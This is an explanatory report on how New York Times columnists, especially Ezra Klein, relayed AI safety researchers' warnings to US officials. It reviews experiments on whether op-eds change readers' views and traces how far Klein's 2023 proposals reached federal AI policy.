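# Newspaper columnists as a channel between AI safety researchers and policymakers

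## How ideas pass from AI researchers through columnists to officials

Since 2023, a handful of widely read newspaper columnists have carried the warnings of AI safety researchers to readers in the US government. The most prominent are Ezra Klein, Ross Douthat and Thomas Friedman, who were all writing for The New York Times when they took up the subject. They interviewed researchers, company staff and former White House officials, and relayed their claims to an audience that includes senators, governors and their aides. It is fairly easy to show that some officials paid attention, but much harder to show that any of them decided something differently as a result.

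The AI safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and company staff who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that much of the community's early money and talent came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning. The community's warnings often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can do, and superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human in nearly every cognitive field.

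Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models and employ many safety researchers. A person who warns a columnist about AI may therefore work for a company with money at stake. The channel ends with policy elites, meaning elected politicians, senior officials, their staff and the think-tank experts who advise them.

### What a columnist does

A columnist writes a regular signed column of opinion or analysis, and today often hosts an interview podcast for the same newspaper. Columnists gather facts much as news reporters do, but use them to argue. CJR's *Almost Persuaded* (2026), a study of the Times opinion desk, gives the example of Lydia Polgreen, a Times columnist who wrote from Lebanon that American policy keeps the country's army weak. A news reporter would probably have attributed that claim to an expert and added a reply from the State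 Department, but Polgreen could assert it herself. A columnist who comes to believe that AGI is near can likewise say so without quoting a sceptic.

The desk's editor, Kathleen Kingsbury, told Maher (2023), in *New York Times opinion editor*, that she had more than a dozen fact-checkers, and columnists must seek a response from people they criticise. Fact-checkers can confirm a quotation or a budget figure, but they can do little to check a forecast about machines that nobody has built. Kingsbury reports to the publisher, not to the executive editor who runs the news side, and the two sides do not coordinate their coverage, so the reporters who cover AI every day have no say over what a columnist writes about it.

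An editorial board publishes unsigned editorials. The Times, in a statement quoted by The Baylor Lariat (2020), describes its own board as a group that reaches a shared view through research and debate. A columnist doesn't have to persuade such a group, so someone who wants to spread a warning needs to convince only one writer.

Podcasts change the channel further because sources can speak at length in their own words. In Semafor's *Mixed Signals* (2025), Klein said that his episodes routinely last an hour and a half, compared with four to eight minutes for a cable news interview, and that people follow them more closely than anything else he does. The claim about attention is his own impression, and he acknowledged in the same conversation that people usually listen while doing something else. Still, ninety minutes is more time than most researchers will get with a senator. The columnist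 still chooses the guests and the questions, and uses the introduction to tell listeners what to make of the guests.

Ezra Klein is a liberal columnist whose podcast, The Ezra Klein Show, regularly ranks in the top ten of Apple's subscriber chart, according to CJR. Axios' *How Ezra Klein's power play is guiding Democrats* (2025) reported that he had spoken privately that year with Kamala Harris, Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, all possible presidential candidates, and had briefed Democratic senators at a party retreat.

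Ross Douthat, a conservative, wrote a Times column and hosted the podcast Interesting Times until July 2026, when he left for the CBS program 60 Minutes. He now also writes weekly for The Free Press (Katz, *Ross Douthat Joins The Free Press as Weekly Columnist*, 2026). The clearest sign of his reach into government is that Vice President JD Vance was a guest on his podcast.

Thomas Friedman, who writes mainly on foreign affairs, earned his column through years as a Times reporter. Any claim about his influence has to cite named officials and dated events, because his career is not evidence of who in government reads him now.

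*Looking for direction, Democrats consult pundits* (Tani, 2025) describes how Democrats sought advice from media figures generally, not just Klein, after losing the 2024 election. The politicians most eager to hear from Klein in 2025 were Democrats, whose party held neither the White House nor a majority in Congress. They could adopt his ideas but do little with them on federal policy.

### Why safety advocates preferred insiders

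For years the AI safety community made little effort to persuade the public. Its members talked to one another, to executives and to the policymakers they could reach directly. Transformer attributes this to a belief that a small group of very able people could solve the problem, and to a fear that publicity would set off a race to build the systems that worried them. The fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought the danger to a wide readership, also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

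*The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, an essay on the strategy of the Centre for Effective Altruism, defines "fidelity" as how much of an idea's nuance survives when it is passed on. A channel has high fidelity if it has room for many ideas, covers them in depth, allows feedback, and reaches people in a setting where they might change their minds. A long personal conversation meets all four conditions, while a political argument on Twitter meets none of them.

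The effective altruism movement had learned from "earning to give" that ideas can lose their qualifications in the press. Earning to give is the advice that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating the money. A 15-page philosophy paper qualified the idea carefully, considering, for example, who would otherwise have filled the job. In the press it became "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre for Effective Altruism grew wary of mass media, and its *Models of Community Building* recommends favouring personal contact and detailed research pieces.

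*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a forum essay, adds political reasons for lobbying officials rather than the public. A public campaign might split voters over AI safety along party lines, and advocates would then lose one party as a partner. Most people care little about a risk that seems remote and strange. Lobbying officials is also faster, which matters to anyone who expects dangerous systems soon. The essay cites biological weapons and asteroid impacts as precedents, since civil servants manage both risks without popular demand. It also notes the objection that advocates had already been trying to persuade policymakers and had not got far enough.

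Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists several results of the inside approach, including President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act. Some advocates had already changed course. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that helped to found the field, announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that its new top priority was broad public communication and policy change. Others still favored the inside approach. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that expert credibility was among the community's strongest assets and that a badly run popular movement could ruin it.

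A columnist with readers in government fitted the older preference surprisingly well, even though a newspaper is a mass medium. The advocate had to persuade only one person, and could do it in the long private conversations that the fidelity model recommends. The columnist then spoke to officials with a standing that the advocate often lacked. A former Biden official told Politico, in a remark repeated by Transformer, that people on the left in Washington regarded effective altruists as "the devil". A ninety-minute interview also leaves room for doubts and exceptions, but it allows less feedback, because a listening official can't object to a weak argument as the host can. It also doesn't keep the subject clear of party politics, since Republicans have an obvious reason to discount a warning relayed by a man who briefs Democratic senators.

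### Four steps from source to decision

A source contacts or briefs a columnist, who selects and simplifies the material. An official reads or hears the result, and a decision follows. An idea can fail at any of these steps. It can also reach the official by another route, which can make the columnist seem more important than they were.

Columnists hear from people who know how to reach them, and the best connected are not necessarily the best informed. This can lead to narrow sourcing, in which a columnist relies on a few people who share employers, funders, friends or assumptions. If five such people agree, they may be repeating one opinion rather than reaching it independently, and a columnist new to the field has no easy way to tell.

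Simplifying researchers' claims also distorts them. If a researcher puts the chance of AGI by a certain year at one in five, a columnist may report the year and leave out the odds. The columnist also chooses which of a guest's ten points becomes the headline, and may pick the one the guest is least sure of.

Publishing a column doesn't guarantee that officials will read it. An aide may read it and never mention it, or an official may skim it and remember only that AI is moving fast. The official may also have already heard the same points, since labs and safety groups brief governments directly. A column that repeats a recent briefing adds little beyond a reminder, though a reminder from a famous writer can move a subject up the agenda.

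Officials may not act even when they have been persuaded. *Abundance*, Klein's 2025 book with Derek Thompson, blames Democratic governments for making it too hard to build, with California as a main example. Klein told Semafor that when he went on Governor Newsom's podcast, Newsom more or less agreed with the book and said he had not been able to fix the problem. Klein took this as a bad sign for his ideas. If officials had thought him wrong, persuading them might have been enough. Columns can also be too slow. During the argument over whether Biden should run again, Klein went back to Twitter because events were moving faster than he could write columns.

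Officials also pass ideas to columnists. Klein calls his meetings with politicians a chance to report on what they think, and several people he and his colleagues interviewed about AI had worked in government. When a column matches a later policy, the columnist may have learned of the policy from the people preparing it.

### Grading the evidence

Much can go wrong between a column and a decision, so it helps to separate four levels of evidence. The table uses invented examples about two fictional people: Ruth Hale, a deputy secretary in a US department, and a columnist who wants the government to make frontier labs report serious accidents.

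| Level | What it requires | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Evidence that an official read or heard the column or interview, or the work it discussed | The department releases emails in which Hale forwards the column to two aides |
| Attribution | A statement by the official, or a document, that credits the column or interview | Hale tells a conference that the column put accident reporting on her desk |
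| Changed view | Evidence that the official thought differently afterwards, and because of it | Hale opposes mandatory reporting in a March memo, hears the columnist's interview in April, and supports reporting in a May memo that cites the interview |
| Policy influence | A decision that would have been different, or later, without the column or interview | Hale's May memo adds a reporting duty to a draft rule that had none, and the drafters confirm that nobody else was asking for one |

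The levels do not always occur in order. An official can act on a column without ever admitting it, so a lack of attribution does not prove that the column had no effect. Attribution can also overstate a column's influence, since a politician loses nothing by praising a popular writer and may win a friendly interview. A changed view is hard to establish from the outside because few officials write down what they believed beforehand, although an experiment that assigns op-eds to readers at random can measure it directly. Policy influence is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened if the column had never run. The best available substitutes are dated drafts, testimony from people who were present, and a check on who else was pressing for the same policy.

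A case from outside AI shows how a seemingly strong story of influence can fall short on this scale. In early September 2025, Klein urged Democratic senators to refuse to fund the government, and they later did so for a record 43 days. Senate Democratic officials told Axios that the column was influential, and its words spread through Senate offices. This is solid evidence of exposure and fair evidence of attribution, though the officials were unnamed and described the senators' motives rather than their own. It does not identify a senator who had meant to vote for the funding and then switched, and Democrats had their own reasons to confront President Trump. In November, when some moderate Democratic senators said they would vote to end the shutdown, Klein urged the party to hold out, but the shutdown ended anyway.

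## What experiments show about opinion columns and policy professionals

Nobody can test how the shutdown vote would have gone without Klein's column, but researchers can show an opinion article to some people and not others, then compare their views. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, ran two such experiments, one with members of the public and one with "elites", a sample that included journalists, law professors and congressional staff. They tested op-eds, which are opinion articles by outside contributors. Their work comes closest to a direct test of how a column affects a reader in Washington, although none of the articles was about AI.

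### Two experiments with real op-eds

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 3,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of five op-eds, chosen at random, or read nothing. Everyone then answered the same questions about the subjects of all five op-eds. The researchers repeated the questions after 10 days and after 30 days, without showing the op-ed again. About 84% of participants answered the first follow-up and 69% the second.

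The op-eds had all appeared in national publications and taken libertarian positions. They argued that users should pay for Amtrak, the national passenger railway, that politicians were bullying climate sceptics, that the US should adopt a flat income tax, that veterans should get vouchers for private health insurance, and that Wall Street does useful work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, employed two of the three researchers and paid the participants, but had agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found.

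For the second experiment, the researchers drew on a list of 32,498 email addresses of people in politics and policy. The list included media professionals, think-tank scholars, lobbyists, state and congressional staff, bankers, and traders, a much broader group than the officials a safety advocate wants to reach. About one in fifteen, or 2,181 people, completed the survey. Because this sample was smaller, the researchers dropped the climate op-ed and tested only the other four. They followed up once, after 10 days, and 1,358 people replied.

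### How far readers moved

The researchers picked one main question per subject in advance, with answers on a 7-point scale. For the Wall Street op-ed, they asked how much confidence people had in bankers and brokers to do the right thing. They also combined four or five questions on each subject into a score. They counted people as agreeing with the op-ed if they scored above the midpoint for members of the public who were given nothing to read.

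| Op-ed | Shift on 7-point scale, public | Shift on 7-point scale, elites | Rise in agreement, public | Rise in agreement, elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | 0.44 | 0.44 | 15 points | 10 points |
| Climate | 0.43 | not tested | 11 points | not tested |
| Flat tax | 0.85 | 0.41 | 20 points | 2 points |
| Veterans | 0.77 | 0.05 | 28 points | 8 points |
| Wall Street | 0.92 | 0.79 | 28 points | 26 points |

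The average shift on the main questions was 0.68 points for the public and 0.42 for elites. Agreement among the public rose by 20 percentage points, from 50% without an op-ed to about 70% with one. Among elites it rose by 12 points, which would move an evenly divided group to 62% agreement. The researchers hadn't planned the agreement measure in advance, and the result depends on the threshold they use to count someone as agreeing. With a lower threshold, the rise among elites shrinks to 6 points.

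The 12-point average for elites also depends heavily on one article. The Wall Street op-ed raised agreement by 26 points, while the flat tax op-ed raised it by 2, too little to distinguish from chance. Coppock and colleagues had expected elites to move less because they have already heard more of the arguments and hold steadier views. That explanation would fit the flat tax result, since people in Washington have argued about the tax for decades.

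The op-eds persuaded even readers who didn't share the writer's politics. Among the public, Republicans and Democrats both moved towards the libertarian position, though Republicans moved further, by 0.88 points on average compared with 0.58. Among elites, the researchers detected no difference between the parties. The op-eds also had almost no effect on opinions about subjects they didn't discuss, which suggests that readers responded to the arguments rather than becoming more libertarian in general.

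About half of the effect had faded after 10 days. In the public sample, the rest remained at 30 days. The researchers tentatively suggest that an op-ed temporarily brings certain considerations to the front of a reader's mind and also supplies information that the reader retains. They did not survey the elites again at 30 days, so it is unclear whether the effect on them also lasted.

The researchers then estimated the cost per mind changed by dividing the cost of an op-ed by the number of readers it persuades. In the most favourable case, an op-ed costs $5,000 to ghostwrite and place, reaches 400,000 people and persuades 20% of them, at about 6 cents each. If it costs $50,000, roughly the price of an advertisement of the same size in The New York Times, reaches 200,000 people and persuades 10%, the cost is $2.50 each. The researchers consider 50 cents to $3 reasonable. These estimates give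 every reader equal weight, whether or not they are involved in policy, and use the effect measured immediately after reading. Counting only the effect that remains after ten days would roughly double the cost.

*Errata*, a later list of ten corrections to the paper, changes none of the paper's conclusions. Three fix sample sizes that the text gave as 3,567, 2,169 and 1,349, although the paper's tables had the right numbers. Another changes the average effects from 0.30 to 0.28 standard deviations for elites and from 0.50 to 0.52 for the public. A standard deviation is a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The paper also overstated the statistical certainty of the flat tax op-ed's effect on elites' main answer. If the op-ed did nothing, an effect that large would turn up about 4 times in 1,000, not less than once in 1,000. Averaged across the four op-eds, elites read for 17 seconds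 less than the public, not 25 to 45 seconds less, although they spent longer than the public on the veterans article. One table held 12 off-topic comparisons, not 16. The remaining three corrections fix authors' names in the reference list.

### What this means for a thousand staff members

Suppose that 1,000 congressional staff have access to a column on AI, half of them already agree with it, and 200 read it. Coppock told YaleNews, in *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), that agreement rose from 50% to between 65% and 70% among people who read an op-ed. That range describes the public better than it does elites, so the table also shows the result using the paper's figure for elites. It assumes that half of the gain disappears after ten days and that the 800 staff who didn't read the column stay evenly divided.

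| | Readers who agree, out of 200 | All staff who agree, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the column | 100 | 500 (50%) |
| Just after, if agreement reaches 65–70% | 130–140 | 530–540 (53–54%) |
| Ten days later | 115–120 | 515–520 (51.5–52%) |
| Just after, if agreement reaches 62% | 124 | 524 (52.4%) |
| Ten days later | 112 | 512 (51.2%) |

A large effect on readers becomes a change of one or two percentage points across the whole staff. A survey of 400 people has a margin of error of nearly five points, so it would almost certainly miss a change that small. The cost per person persuaded is also different when only staff are counted. At the elite rate, a $5,000 op-ed would cost about $210 for each staff member persuaded and about $420 for each one still persuaded ten days later.

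The change could still matter, depending on what those 12 people work on. The column may have done more than a national advertising campaign could if one of them is drafting a bill on AI, but probably nothing if all 12 work on farm policy. Readers can also pass an article on, which the experiments did not measure. Coppock and colleagues cite earlier research that lawmakers routinely circulate op-eds to colleagues during legislative debates.

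### Limits of the experiments

The researchers gave participants the op-eds to read. In ordinary life, people skip articles by writers they expect to disagree with, as a Republican aide might skip a Klein column, and they read in a hurry among other news. The researchers therefore say that their estimates may be an upper bound on how much op-eds persuade people.

A regular columnist might be more persuasive than an outside contributor, since readers who come back every week presumably trust the writer. But those readers may already agree, which leaves less room to persuade them. The experiments can't settle this. They also can't show how persuasive a podcast is, because the public spent two to four minutes on each op-ed, which is very different from listening to a ninety-minute interview.

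It is also uncertain how well the results apply to AI. In 2023 many officials had heard few arguments about advanced AI, so a column on it might have changed their views more easily than one on the flat tax. By late 2026 they had heard many more arguments. To be persuaded by a column that warns of superintelligence, readers also have to accept a forecast, while the five op-eds mostly discussed familiar institutions.

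The most serious limit is that the researchers measured answers to a questionnaire. On the scale of evidence set out earlier, they showed that the columns changed views, but not that the columns influenced policy.

### What legislators and their staff read

National Journal's *Washington in the Information Age* (2017) surveyed 1,190 Washington professionals, including 154 congressional staff and 401 federal executives, about how they prepare for a critical vote. To get up to speed quickly, 71% used news publications and websites. To form an opinion, 62% used research reports and 60% used news. Congressional staff ranked research reports first for forming an opinion, the Congressional Research Service (the research arm of Congress) second and news third. News came first again when staff wanted to influence other people. A column may therefore be more useful to an aide as a quick introduction,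 or as something to show a colleague, than as the basis for a position, although the survey didn't separate opinion columns from reporting.

The Social Media Monthly's *Congressional Staff Love To Tweet, But Wary Of Social Media* reported a similar order of trust in a poll of congressional and federal staff. For policy information, about 90% trusted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, 88% trusted the Congressional Research Service, and 79% trusted think tanks.

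According to *Washington's Media Maze*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, congressional staff have little time for subjects that Congress isn't debating, but when they need information within two hours, they overwhelmingly turn to major news sites and internet searches. A column about AI that nobody on Capitol Hill reads when it is published could therefore be the first thing an aide finds months later, when a bill reaches committee.

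The Times reaches Democrats much better than Republicans. In the National Journal survey, 81% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans relied on it for Washington news. In a survey of 200 policy insiders by Avoq, a public affairs firm, described in PR Daily's *By the Numbers*, 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans named the Times as their most trusted news source. Democrats were also more likely to listen to podcasts regularly (58% to 44%). In Avoq's *2026 Media Habits Report*, Klein was the most followed opinion leader among Democratic insiders, the congressional reporter Jake Sherman among Republicans, and Elon Musk among those Avoq classed as MAGA. Avoq's announcement gave no sample size, but the result for Klein is consistent with his known contacts among Democratic politicians.

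Many insiders think the media are influential. In Avoq's survey of 200 people, 59% said national journalists had a very or somewhat big influence on policy decisions. In a 2026 survey of 400 insiders, reported in Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026), half thought podcasts rivalled or exceeded traditional media in influence. Both surveys measured perceived influence, and the firms behind them sell communications services, which gives the firms a reason to publicise such answers.

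Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. This correlation doesn't prove that the groups misled them, since staff with certain views may simply prefer certain sources, but it makes it harder to assume that experienced aides correct for a narrow range of sources.

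### Whether coverage moves legislatures

Political scientists have studied media influence on legislatures mainly as agenda-setting, meaning influence over which subjects politicians take up, regardless of what they decide. *Minimal or Massive* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2011) describes a tally of 19 earlier studies. Twelve found that news outlets affected a political agenda, and eight of those found a considerable effect.

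The broadest test, *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?* (Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, 2016), compared the subjects of 97,634 parliamentary questions in seven European countries with front-page newspaper coverage (radio news in Denmark) between 1995 and 2011. Coverage influenced the subjects of questions more than the reverse. Opposition parties responded more than governing parties, probably because news tends to be negative and helps them attack the government. If the same holds in the US, Democrats had more use for alarming columns about AI in 2025 than Republicans, who ran the government.

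Parliamentary questions seldom change policy, and Vliegenthart and colleagues call them "verbal skirmishes". They note that earlier Belgian research found media mattered more for symbolic acts like these than for substantive ones. They also say the evidence for media influence looks stronger when researchers ask politicians about it than when they compare coverage with what politicians do, which is a good reason to discount the Washington surveys a little. Technology may also be a hard subject to get politicians to take up. Science, technology and communications made up 3.2% of the coverage but only 2.0% of the questions, while health made up 4.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

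Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used Twitter messages to compare the priorities of US legislators and the public during the 2013–2014 Congress. They sorted the messages by topic and tested which group's attention to a topic predicted the other's. Legislators were more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, even after the researchers accounted for media coverage, and they responded more to their own supporters than to the general public. A columnist popular with a party's supporters might therefore reach its legislators indirectly. However, if Congress takes up AI soon after a column appears, the column may not be the cause, because the columnist and legislators may both be responding to voters.

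*Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* cites a 2017 study by Shapiro and Hemphill that compared coverage in the Times with tweets from members of Congress. The match varied between policy areas, so the newspaper and Congress may not share an agenda on a given issue.

### Research on AI coverage

Recent research on AI in the news mostly examines the coverage itself. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) looks at which harms news outlets around the world emphasise, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks across countries and across outlets with different politics. Neither measures what officials did with the coverage. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, mentions Köstler and Ossewaarde's 2022 study of German news and parliamentary documents, in which AI appeared as a driver of national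 development. Such a study can compare the language of journalists and politicians, but when the language is similar, it can't show which group took it from the other.

Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy. In it, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which put AI level with experts and web searches. An official may now read a columnist's argument in a chatbot's summary without opening the column or knowing who wrote it, which makes exposure to columns harder to trace.

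No published study appears to have measured whether a column or podcast about AI changed an official's views or decisions. Researchers could adapt the op-ed experiment fairly easily by sending a column on AI to a random half of a list of congressional staff and surveying everyone on the list a month later. The main difficulty would be getting enough staff to respond.

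## Ezra Klein's 2023 advice to AI safety researchers about Washington

No one has run that experiment yet, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. One of the earliest is Ezra Klein's work in 2023. In March he relayed AI safety researchers' warnings to Times readers almost unaltered. By July he was telling the researchers which of their proposals he expected Washington to reject, and complaining that they had hardly tried to meet the policymakers who would decide.

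### From a warning to a list of policies

Klein started from a concern about how companies would make money from AI, rather than from the safety community's concerns. In a February column, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *The danger of AI is one we're not talking about* (2023), he argued that people were ignoring this question and asking only what AI could do. He feared a chatbot that used personal data to manipulate people for advertisers. He quoted Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, and Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI systems.

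Klein moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018 and tried to spend time regularly with people working on AI. In *This Changes Everything* (12 March 2023), he quoted Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. Christiano thought that once AI was having a large impact, the world could become unrecognisable within years, and possibly months. Klein also cited a 2022 survey of AI experts, whose median answer gave a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and would die out or permanently lose power as a result. He concluded that humanity had to adapt faster or make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow AI down, but did not say who should make that decision or how.

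That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* cited Klein's February column as an argument that speed should not be the main concern. In *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023), a podcast episode of 7 April, Klein discussed his "mixed feelings" about a pause and explained why he worried less about rogue AI than about the incentives of the companies and countries building AI.

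On 11 April Klein released *What Biden's Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do* (2023), an interview with Alondra Nelson. As acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, she had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a document of more than 70 pages published in October 2022. The Blueprint called for people to be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human, get a clear explanation of a system's decision, and have a say in how AI is developed. Most of it had no legal force. According to The New York Times' episode notes, they also discussed a "public option" for AI development. Nelson had left the government by then, but she could tell Klein's listeners, some of them safety researchers, how officials had been thinking.

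Klein assessed her Blueprint five days later in *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (2023). He liked its aims but thought it might be too broad, because no existing AI system came close to meeting it. For example, it demanded explanations, but experts kept telling him that they had made no progress on interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside an AI model.

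He then listed five priorities of his own:

- more spending by AI companies on interpretability
- strong cybersecurity at firms building large systems
- evaluations and audits, with public institutions to monitor them
- some liability for companies when their models cause harm
- limits on how human AI systems may seem, especially to children, and on using AI companions to manipulate consumers

Klein called the Future of Life Institute's policy recommendations "strong", but he left a pause off his list. In March he had mainly relayed the researchers' message. Now he shared much of their concern but asked the government for something different.

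### Which proposals he thought could pass

Klein explained his choices in *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), a podcast episode released on 24 July by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. The host, Rob Wiblin, had asked readers of an effective altruism forum for questions in *What should I ask Ezra Klein about AI policy proposals?* (2023).

Klein thought advocates would lose if they asked for a pause on the grounds that AI might kill everyone. He preferred to require companies to meet a standard before releasing a product. Congress could, for example, demand a level of interpretability that no major system could reach, and he admitted that meeting the standard might be impossible. A strict version would therefore have worked much like a pause, but it would have been easier to defend to voters as quality control. AI companies, however, would have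 seen the effect immediately and told Congress.

Klein saw liability as another way to make companies slow down. He compared AI to a microwave oven, whose manufacturer is responsible if it explodes because of poor design, but not if someone hits another person with it. Courts could ask what harm an AI developer should reasonably have predicted or tested for. Klein thought it would be negligent to release a model that could really help someone build a biological weapon if its developer knew that users could bypass the safeguards.

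Klein was less sure about audits, although they were on his April list. He had talked to some of the auditors and was far from convinced that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them. A weak audit might only reassure people, which he called "audit-washing". A model that kept learning after release would be even harder to audit.

Klein had gone back and forth on licensing, which would require a company to get government permission to train the largest models. Licensing seems obvious to anyone who thinks of advanced AI as a weapon, but it looks like a gift to Google, Meta and Microsoft, which can afford the lawyers, to anyone who sees a profitable consumer technology. Klein expected Congress to take the second view and balk at protecting a monopoly. He added that he was not saying the people who feared a weapon were wrong.

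He doubted even more that countries would accept an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Uranium is hard to obtain and enrich, and the world had seen what happened to Hiroshima. He saw no such obvious bottleneck for AI, and most people did not yet think it very destructive. He asked whether the United States would bomb Brazil if Brazil wanted its own powerful AI for national defence.

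Klein most favored public funding for research, with a good share for safety and interpretability. Wiblin called this a "Manhattan Project for AI safety". Klein would have dropped the name because he thought few people believed they needed such a project. But he considered the spending affordable and politically possible. Congress could write the safety goals into the funding law. Even an institution with broader aims would be useful, because the government could redirect it towards safety later.

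He also wanted to stop companies from making money by using AI to manipulate consumers, and he wanted the government to pay for systems that the market neglected. It might, for example, offer a billion dollars for an AI that solved a scientific problem such as predicting how proteins fold. He admitted he had no worked-out policy for changing business models. He said effective altruists neglected the subject partly because they were uncomfortable criticising capitalism. Wiblin replied that many of them already blamed competition between companies for the danger.

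Much of this advice depended on how fast AI would improve. In 2023 Klein doubted that AGI would arrive soon, though by 2025 he thought it was close. He said that new institutions could keep up with moderate progress, but that policy would fall hopelessly behind a very rapid takeoff. He also said he did not trust his own views on the speed. A researcher who expected rapid progress therefore had reason to discount Klein's preference for building institutions gradually, even if Klein was right about Congress.

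### Moving to Washington

Klein said that when he asked his "AI risk friends" about Nelson's work, they asked who she was. They had not read the main Senate speech on AI or heard of Ted Lieu, a California congressman active on the subject. He thought policymakers were relying too heavily on the people building AI, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, partly because of the researchers' absence.

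Klein based his advice on "punctuated equilibrium", the political science theory that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes suddenly. He expected Congress to act on AI after something went wrong, perhaps a death, a huge scam or a failure of critical infrastructure. Legislators would then take up ideas that were already available, from people they already knew and trusted. He therefore advised safety experts to publish detailed proposals, let critics attack them, and spend years getting to know congressional staff. A report with seven readers could succeed if five of them were aides working on the issue.

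A small number of people could do all this. Klein estimated that the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank with great influence on social programmes, had fewer than 200 employees. He also described a cryptocurrency nonprofit with perhaps a dozen staff. When Congress suddenly fought over cryptocurrency rules, people called the nonprofit because it was already in Washington and had built relationships there.

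Many safety researchers worked in San Francisco for the companies whose products they feared, and Klein suspected that they stayed because the work was exciting. He said that someone willing to devote their life to AI risk but not to live in Washington was "not that afraid". Wiblin suggested instead that most people in the field had assumed mainstream politicians would take no interest, an assumption he called a massive blunder. He also pointed out that if AI progressed very quickly, decisions inside the labs might matter more than any in Washington. Klein answered that investors and parent companies were making more of those decisions, so safety-minded employees now had less power.

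Klein acknowledged that some groups were already doing policy work and fellowships were placing AI experts in congressional offices, but his main example was wrong. He said that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had given his big AI speech at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University group partly funded by effective altruists, and he presented this as a return on their money. Wiblin inserted a correction into the recording, saying that Schumer had spoken at the similarly named Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The chair of CSIS said Schumer chose it because it was a bipartisan national security think tank (CSIS, 2023).

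### What reached federal policy

Several of the ideas Klein discussed entered federal policy or Senate plans in 2023 and 2024, but other people had also been promoting them.

| Idea | Others who supported or raised it | Federal outcome by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Future of Life Institute | Not adopted |
| Licences for large models | Sam Altman | Not adopted |
| Testing before release | Nelson's Blueprint, Schumer | Developers of the most powerful models had to report test results |
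| Explanations of AI decisions | Nelson's Blueprint, Schumer | A stated Senate priority, but no general legal requirement |
| Public research money | Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella | A Senate plan recommended more |
| Developer liability | Schumer listed it for discussion | No new federal law |
| Limits on manipulative business models | Schumer raised the danger | No new federal law |

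President Biden created the reporting duty in his order of 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). According to LegisTrack's summary, the reports were to cover training, ownership of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests (attempts to make a model misbehave). The order also called for public test environments, a modest version of the government capacity that Klein wanted.

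The people who shaped the order had more direct sources than a newspaper column. Biden's science advisers and Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Biden questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several others. Good Morning America reported that Barack Obama consulted company leaders, advocates and academics to help shape the administration's approach. Bruce Reed, the White House aide in charge of AI strategy, met the technology critic Tristan Harris and his colleagues that spring, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Nelson's Blueprint also informed the order (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*). These accounts support Klein's claim that policymaking depends on personal contact, but they don't credit his columns or interviews.

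The timing in the Senate also weakens the case for Klein's influence. Schumer announced his first AI framework on 13 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury, three days before Klein published his five priorities. The framework already included independent testing before release, and Schumer had been circulating it for months, according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. Klein welcomed the effort in his column.

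Klein's and Schumer's priorities match most closely on explanations. In June, two months after Klein put interpretability at the top of his list, Schumer called explainability "perhaps the most important" issue. But his speech, published in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, followed talks with more than 100 experts and others, and the Blueprint had made the same demand the year before. Schumer also wanted something milder than Klein did. He wanted users to get a simple account of why a system gave an answer, without companies having to reveal their algorithms. Klein told 80,000 Hours that he had "been around these conversations", in which people warned Schumer that explainability might be impossible. Klein therefore knew what Schumer was hearing, and he may have learned as much from the Senate as it learned from him.

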